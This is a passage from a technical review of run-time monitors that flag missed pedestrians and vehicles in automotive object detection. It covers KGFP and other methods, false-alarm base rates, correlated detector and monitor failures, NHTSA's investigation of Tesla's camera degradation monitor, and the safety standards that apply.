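### Which parts of the design matter?

Most of the other monitors were unsupervised. They learned what safe images look like and flagged anything different. On COCO, the three that used YOLOv8's features had AUROCs of 52.5% to 54.3%, close to chance. Many of the people YOLOv8 misses are evidently in ordinary-looking images, so looking for unfamiliar images doesn't help much.

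Unfamiliarity was more informative on COCO-O, where one unsupervised method had an average AUROC of 68.9% and another had recall 4.6 percentage points higher than KGFP's on sketches. YOLOv8 misses most of the people in sketches, which differ from photographs in obvious ways.

KGFP's labels and YOLOv8 features seem to matter more than the angle between its two representations. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier on the same features, recall on COCO fell by less than a point:

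| Version of KGFP | COCO | Average on COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.5% | 34.2% |
| Ordinary classifier instead of the angle | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| No attention between YOLOv8's three grids | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| No attention to DINO's summary | 83.4% | 32.5% |
| No attention at all | 82.3% | 31.1% |

Replacing DINO with any of three other general vision networks also made little difference, and recall on COCO stayed between 84.4% and 85.1%. The training settings could matter much more. Two of the tested combinations of embedding size and training algorithm reached only 65.1% and 67.1%, barely better than having no monitor.

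The most useful missing comparison is a monitor trained on the same labels with only YOLOv8's features. Zimmermann and colleagues state that DINO improves on detector features alone, but every version in their table uses DINO somewhere. The monitors that used only YOLOv8's features had no examples of missed people to learn from. The comparison matters in practice because running DINO takes significant extra computation, and the researchers haven't measured the delay.

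### Monitors that use only the detector's features

Keser and Knoll (2026) show in *LFA* that a detector's own features can be enough for a useful warning. Their monitor flags a street image if the detector has missed any vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. It averages the features from each of four layers and learns how much weight to give each layer. They trained it on images outside the detector's training set, which avoids a weakness of KGFP's training data.

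They also compared it with a monitor trained on the detector's confidence scores, a baseline missing from the KGFP study.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, features from four layers |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.716 |

The scores of the boxes a detector returns can give some information about objects it missed, perhaps because difficult scenes lower the scores of visible objects too. Adding the detector's internal features improved the monitor a lot on KITTI but very little on BDD100K, which is larger and more varied. Some of the monitor's apparent false alarms on KITTI came from images where annotators had left objects unlabelled.

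An alarm for missed objects can also use several successive frames, since a pedestrian may disappear gradually behind a parked car. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this with a LiDAR detector on 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, looking only for misses up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

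Such an AUROC causes many false alarms. The detector missed an object in 918 of the 6,019 frames. To catch 95% of those frames, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the frames with no missed object. This produced about 870 correct flags and 3,870 false alarms, so only 18% of its flags were correct, compared with 15% if it had flagged every frame.

A simpler monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which makes a high score somewhere in the frame more likely.

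### Occlusion, blur and clutter

Zimmermann and colleagues don't break down KGFP's results by occlusion, blur or clutter. They suggest that DINO captures details such as partial occlusion and unusual poses, but they haven't tested this. Their closest result is the modest improvement in rain, snow and fog. Keser and Knoll don't break down their results by occlusion either.

Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, found that YOLOv8 missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians in KITTI, compared with 3% of fully visible ones. They also propose recognising occlusion without training a model on occlusion, by multiplying the height of a pedestrian's box by the distance to the nearest surface inside it, as estimated from the camera image.

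For fully visible people of similar height, the height of a person's box multiplied by the distance to the nearest surface in it is roughly constant. A person 10 metres away with a box 120 pixels high gives 1,200, and so does a person 20 metres away with a box 60 pixels high. If a car 13 metres away partly hides the second person, the nearest surface is the car, and the product falls to 780. The method separated heavily occluded pedestrians from visible ones with an AUROC of 0.909.

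The method could provide the occlusion measurement an uncertainty wrapper needs, but only for pedestrians the detector has found. The researchers also tested it on all labelled pedestrians, including those the detector missed, and got an AUROC of 0.888. For that test they used boxes drawn by annotators, which a car on the road doesn't have.

KITTI's occlusion labels would still be useful for testing a monitor like KGFP. Researchers could count how many of the missed pedestrians at each occlusion level were in flagged images. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) distinguishes people hidden by objects in the scene from people hidden by other pedestrians, and researchers could also count these two groups separately. Suppose a detector misses 80 people in crowds and 20 behind parked cars, and the monitor flags images containing 72 of those in crowds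 and 8 of those behind cars. The monitor covers 80% of all misses but only 40% of those behind cars.

### Where is the missed object?

KGFP and the monitors by Keser and Knoll and by Yatbaz and colleagues assess each frame as a whole and don't indicate where a missed object is. Their warnings therefore can't be used to decide whether a car should brake for someone ahead or ignore someone on a distant pavement. Zimmermann and colleagues list locating missed objects as future work.

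*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not need to predict where an object has been missed. The system first runs a detector on a low-resolution image, and the car's planner chooses an action. It then adds an imaginary object at one position after another and checks whether the planner would choose a different action. If a car 30 metres ahead would make the planner brake, that part of the image is worth examining more closely, but the system can skip an area three lanes away if a car there would change nothing.

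It then runs a detector at higher resolution on the areas that matter and on any detections the current action depends on. If the new results change the action, it repeats the process. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames as a system that processed the whole image at the higher resolution, using about a quarter of the pixels.

This works well for objects that are too small or distant for the first detector to find, because a sharper image can reveal them. But Pham Cong and colleagues measured agreement with the high-resolution detector, not with the ground truth. Both detectors will miss a pedestrian who is completely hidden by a van, and the two systems will then agree on the wrong action.

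## How far can a safety-critical system rely on these warnings?

A warning makes a system safer only if it leads to a useful response. In a test, researchers can exclude flagged frames and measure the detector's recall on the rest. On the road, the system still has to control a moving car during those frames, including any in which the detector has missed a pedestrian.

### What a warning triggers

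Zimmermann and colleagues name two possible responses to a warning, making a minimal risk manoeuvre or asking a human operator. A minimal risk manoeuvre usually means slowing down and stopping where the vehicle is least likely to cause harm. A system could also use a second sensor or look from another position.

Slowing down requires the least information from a monitor, because it works even if the monitor can't locate the missed object. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h. The drawback is needless slowing, which annoys passengers and can surprise the driver behind. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That finding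 covers only the braking those cars did, and a car that slowed every few seconds might be more hazardous.

A second sensor helps if the cause of the miss doesn't affect it. Radar works in glare and fog that blind a camera, but a parked van can block both. Another viewpoint can reveal what the van hides, as it did for the hidden targets in He's robot simulations. A robot arm can stop and move its camera, and a car can creep forward at a junction, but a car on an open road at 90 km/h has little choice of viewpoint.

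A human driver needs the most time to respond to a warning. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels 37.5 metres before braking and another 45 metres before it stops. The warning therefore has to come at least 3.3 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A warning one second before impact would count as a success in most of the tests described so far, but it would be too late for the driver to start braking.

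Drivers also pay less attention when a system usually works without their help, which is called automation complacency. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes how Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching the road. According to Tesla's owner's manual, this check doesn't activate when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. A human fallback may therefore depend on another camera-based monitor that also doesn't work in some conditions.

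### How many alarms are justified?

Dangerous misses are rare, which makes even a good monitor wrong most of the time that it sounds. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 contains a dangerous miss, and the monitor catches 90% of those frames and flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 frames we'd expect:

| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a dangerous miss | 100 | 90 |
| Without one | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

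Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are justified. At 30 frames per second, the monitor raises about 1.5 false alarms every second.

For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 90% of the misses, the monitor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%. Even then it would raise a false alarm every 37 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per hour would require a rate of about 1 in 108,000 frames. Researchers often report results at a 5% false alarm rate, which is useful for comparing methods but far too high for an emergency signal in a car.

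A monitor can be useful even when few of its alarms are justified, because some needless responses do little harm. With 4,995 false alarms for every 90 justified ones, a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a justified case outweighs the drawbacks of about 55 needless responses. Running a second detector on the flagged frame easily meets this test because it takes only a little computation. Easing off the accelerator near a crossing may also meet it. Emergency braking on a motorway probably doesn't, since each needless stop could itself cause a collision.

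A system could use a low threshold for minor responses and a much higher threshold for drastic ones. This works only if the chance of failure rises with the monitor's score, which was not the case for the degradation monitor under defocus blur.

### Alarms that last several frames

One remedy is to respond only when the monitor flags several frames in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would work very well. The chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. At 30 frames per second, that is about one false response every four and a half minutes. Waiting for the third frame would delay the response by only 67 ms.

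However, consecutive frames are not independent. They show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused a false alarm in one frame, such as a wet road or an odd shadow, is usually still there in the next. Suppose a frame that follows a false alarm has a 90% chance of being a false alarm too. The monitor still flags 5% of frames overall, but the flags come in runs that average ten frames. A run of at least three frames starts about every eight seconds.

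With that much correlation, the system would have to wait for 36 flagged frames in a row to get back to one false alarm every four and a half minutes. That takes 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels about 30 metres.

Dangerous misses also come in runs of consecutive frames, which changes the base rate. A rate of 1 frame in 1,000 could mean a single three-second miss every 50 minutes. The three-frame rule would raise about 365 false alarms in that time. Even if it caught every such miss, fewer than 0.3% of its alarms would be justified, compared with 1.8% when we count frames. Counting frames makes the monitor look better because a three-second miss contributes 90 frames and a typical false alarm only ten.

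The same correlation makes a monitor less likely to eventually flag a long miss. If it had an independent 10% chance of failing to warn on each frame, it would almost certainly flag at least one of the 90 frames. But if it fails to warn because a van hides the pedestrian, it will probably keep failing until the pedestrian steps out. Yatbaz and colleagues got only a small gain from using four LiDAR frames instead of one, which is about what one would expect if the frames mostly repeat each other.

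A developer should count separate events on long, unedited drives. The most important figures from these drives are false alarms per hour and the share of dangerous misses that the monitor flags early enough for the chosen response.

### When the detector and monitor fail together

The most dangerous frames are those in which the detector fails and the monitor stays silent. Their share is

undetected risk = P(detector fails) × P(monitor silent, given that the detector fails)

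Suppose the detector fails on 1% of frames. If the monitor misses 10% of those failures, undetected failures occur on 1% × 10% = 0.1% of frames. If it misses 60% because the same obstacle makes both models fail, they occur on 1% × 60% = 0.6% of frames, so the monitor reduces the risk of an undetected failure by less than half.

The share of failures that the monitor misses depends on which failures the test contains. For example, if a test has 900 failures caused by blur and 100 caused by occlusion, and the monitor misses 40 of the blur failures (4.4%) and 60 of the occlusion failures (60%), it misses 10% overall. That figure is correct for the test's mix of failures, but the mix may be different where the system is used. In a city with parked cars on every street, where occlusion causes 80% of the failures and blur causes the rest, a monitor with the same miss rate for each type would miss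 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 4.4% = 49% of them.

Reporting the monitor's miss rate separately for blur, occlusion and clutter would show whether it is high for any one of them, provided the test includes enough failures of each kind. If a test contains only 20 occlusion failures and the monitor misses 12, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate under occlusion runs from about 36% to 81%.

Adding more monitors doesn't necessarily help. A second monitor that also misses a tenth of failures would reduce the undetected risk from 0.1% to 0.01% if its errors were independent of the first monitor's. But if both process the same camera image and a pedestrian isn't visible in it, the second monitor adds almost nothing. KGFP combines two networks that learned in different ways, which may protect it against errors specific to either one, but both depend on what the camera recorded. The spline surrogate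 is an extreme case of dependence, because its estimate largely copies the confidence score it is supposed to check.

To be usefully independent of the detector, a check needs a different source of information. For example, a map can show that there is a bus stop behind a parked van, and a camera on a lamp post can view both sides of the van from above. These sources also have faults, but they are less likely to fail at the same time as the detector.

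### Tesla's visibility monitor

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is examining joint failures of this kind as part of its current investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021 Tesla began phasing out radar and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This monitor is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view, and to warn the driver.

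NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It closed the evaluation in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and, on the same day, began an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

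In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where the alert came too late or not at all. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The conditions that should have triggered a warning had apparently impaired both the detector and the monitor.

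These crashes show that joint failure happens, but not how often. Suppose dust hides a vehicle ahead on 100 occasions. The monitor warns in time on 90 and the drivers brake, while 5 of the other 10 end in a crash. An investigator who studied only the crashes would find that the monitor failed to warn in time in every case, although it had caught 90% of the failures. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

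Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated versions.

The regulator's questions are a good guide to the evidence that any monitor needs. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, 2026, it asks Tesla for:

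- the monitor's counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the threshold behind them
- the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust
- the reduced-visibility conditions that the monitor can't recognise
- any change made to reduce false alarms and needless braking, with its effect on missed warnings

The letter also requires Tesla to give the delay in three stages: from when an obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it, from first detection to any alert, and from an alert until FSD disengages. A published AUROC doesn't include any of these times, though a driver who needs 3.3 seconds depends on their total.

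In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers' ability to respond. The regulator thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's ability to detect hazards was impaired, so even a correct warning might not have helped if they didn't notice it.

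NHTSA also wants all material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests an argument for a second sensor, but NHTSA hasn't described the contents.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the questions, including the one about reducing false alarms, to September 23. The answer about the monitor's error counts was still due on August 12. In a report on a crash in October 2026, Digital Trends still describes the investigation as an engineering analysis, and NHTSA has not yet established a defect. Without the error counts, outsiders can't calculate how often Tesla's monitor fails.

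### Thresholds in new conditions

A developer chooses an alarm threshold on one set of images, but the monitor's scores can shift when the camera, weather or software changes. The table shows the effect of moving every score up or down by the same amount in a simple model, where the scores for good frames and for failures are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Before the shift, the threshold gives 5% false alarms and catches 90% of failures.

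| Shift in all scores | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.4% | 61% |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 78% |
| None | 5% | 90% |
| +0.5 | 13% | 96% |
| +1.0 | 26% | 99% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row, because shifting all the scores equally doesn't change their order. A developer who tested the monitor on new images and looked only at AUROC would conclude that nothing had changed.

People will quickly notice an upward shift because it is a nuisance. A downward shift is harder to notice because the only visible sign is fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement. NHTSA asks about this kind of problem in its letter to Tesla. Tesla has announced direct photon counting, a new way of processing camera data that it claims eliminates the effect of glare, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its monitor's thresholds as a result.

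Operators don't need ground truth to track the share of frames that a monitor flags, and a sudden change in that share is a reason to investigate. Resetting the threshold automatically is riskier. Suppose a monitor normally flags 5% of frames, and software adjusts the threshold to keep it at 5% in heavy fog, where the detector fails on 30% of frames. Even if every flagged frame were a real failure, the monitor would catch only a sixth of the failures. A rise in alarms may mean that the monitor has drifted or that the detector is failing more often, and operators need labelled examples from the new conditions to tell which.

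Monitors also have training ranges of their own, and KGFP didn't reliably raise the alarm on tattoos and cartoons, which lay outside its range.

Any model added to check whether the monitor is within its range would have a limited range too, so the chain of checks has to end in a simple rule. For example, an uncertainty wrapper can check that the vehicle is inside an approved area. A system could also apply a fixed speed limit whenever the rain sensor passes a set value. Such rules are crude and will sometimes slow a car for no reason, but an engineer can list the cases they cover.

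Someone who alters a scene to fool a detector may be able to fool its monitor too, so error rates measured on accidental failures don't apply to attacks.

### Do elaborate monitors beat simple ones?

The detector already produces a confidence score, so a more complicated monitor is worth adding only if it predicts failures better than that score does. Researchers haven't always made that comparison. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reviews methods for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. It found four separate research fields working on the problem, each with its own metrics and baselines. A method could therefore be the best in its field without ever being compared with a strong method from another.

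The paper also criticises the failures that researchers choose to test. Many studies use images of things that the classifier was never trained to name, so any answer it gives is wrong. In most applications, classifiers also fail on familiar things that look different from usual. Occlusion, blur and clutter cause this neglected kind of failure, for example when a pedestrian is half hidden. A monitor that recognises unfamiliar kinds of object may not be particularly good at recognising familiar ones in poor conditions.

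In the object-detection studies that compared a monitor with confidence scores, the monitor usually did better, but by very different amounts. Keser and Knoll's monitor, for example, had a clear advantage on KITTI but very little on BDD100K. A developer can't assume that an advantage measured on one dataset will hold on another, and should test the confidence score on the same images whenever they evaluate a monitor.

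AUROC can also hide large differences in how many failures monitors catch at the low false-alarm rates a car requires. In an invented example, two monitors both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first scores half of all failures above every good frame and scores the rest no differently from good frames. The second scores failures slightly higher than good frames on average, with a lot of overlap. If false alarms are acceptable on only 0.1% of frames, the first monitor catches 50% of failures and the second catches less than 2%. When failures are rare, only the part of the ROC curve with very few false alarms matters in practice, and AUROC gives that part almost no weight.

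### Measuring the effect on safety

A better test would measure how the monitor affects the whole system. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring safety gain (the danger the monitor removes), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability cost (the harm the monitor does to the system's ordinary performance).

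A simplified example shows how a monitor's effect on safety differs from its usual scores. Suppose a driverless shuttle makes 1,000 simulated trips without a monitor, and 40 of them end in a collision because the detector missed someone. A monitor sounds an alarm in 36 of those 40 trips, but 11 of the alarms come too late for the shuttle to stop. The monitor also causes 60 needless stops.

| Measure | Result |
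|---|---|
| Collisions preceded by an alarm | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Safety gain | 25 collisions avoided |
| Residual hazard | 15 collisions |
| Availability cost | 60 needless stops |

This monitor catches 90% of failures by the usual count, but it removes 63% of the danger as measured by collisions. That reduction also depends on the shuttle's brakes and speed, so the same monitor could improve safety much more in a slower vehicle.

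Guerin and colleagues found in their examples that how good a monitor seemed depended on how it was evaluated. Their method requires developers to state their safety assumptions, such as which misses count as dangerous and what the vehicle does after an alarm. This makes results harder to compare between systems, but developers have to settle those questions anyway.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) sets out three requirements that an evaluation should check. The monitor should guarantee that the system never reaches a dangerous state, keep the system available, and work within time and hardware limits. The first two requirements conflict because stopping a shuttle in response to alarms makes it safer but less available.

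Researchers often evaluate detection methods separately from the complete system because the methods are general enough to use in many systems, according to the survey. This is convenient for research, but it leaves out the system's response, the delay and the consequences of false alarms. Simulation is a practical way to include them. Sadeghi and colleagues used it to count a car's collisions under different versions of its perception software, and a similar test could compare the same car with and without a monitor. The simulated obstacles would have to affect the detector and the monitor realistically, or the test would miss cases where both fail together.

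### What safety standards require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two international standards that deal with this kind of problem in road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, because a function isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A typical example is a camera that works poorly in low sun. Developers have to identify such limitations and the conditions that trigger them, then reduce the risk by improving the function or restricting its use. They also have to look for hazardous situations nobody has thought of yet, and keep looking once the vehicles are on the road.

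ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety requirements for AI components in vehicles, the data used to develop them, and the evidence that they remain safe during operation. A run-time monitor can be part of that evidence. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for monitors, so developers have to define an acceptable risk for their own system and justify it.

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that accuracy on a test set can't provide enough evidence for Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, and that a system also needs ways to detect and control unsafe behaviour while it runs. For a function that operates continuously, this level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years of continuous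 driving by one car.

A detector and a monitor used together can each be less reliable than either would need to be alone, but both must still be very reliable. Suppose the detector fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. To reach the target of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the monitor and the response it triggers could let through only 1 in 100,000 of those failures. A monitor that catches 90% of them, with a response that always works, reduces the rate by a factor of ten, to one in 10,000 hours. The remaining factor of 10,000 would have to come from a better detector, sensors that fail for different reasons, or limits on where and how fast the vehicle drives.
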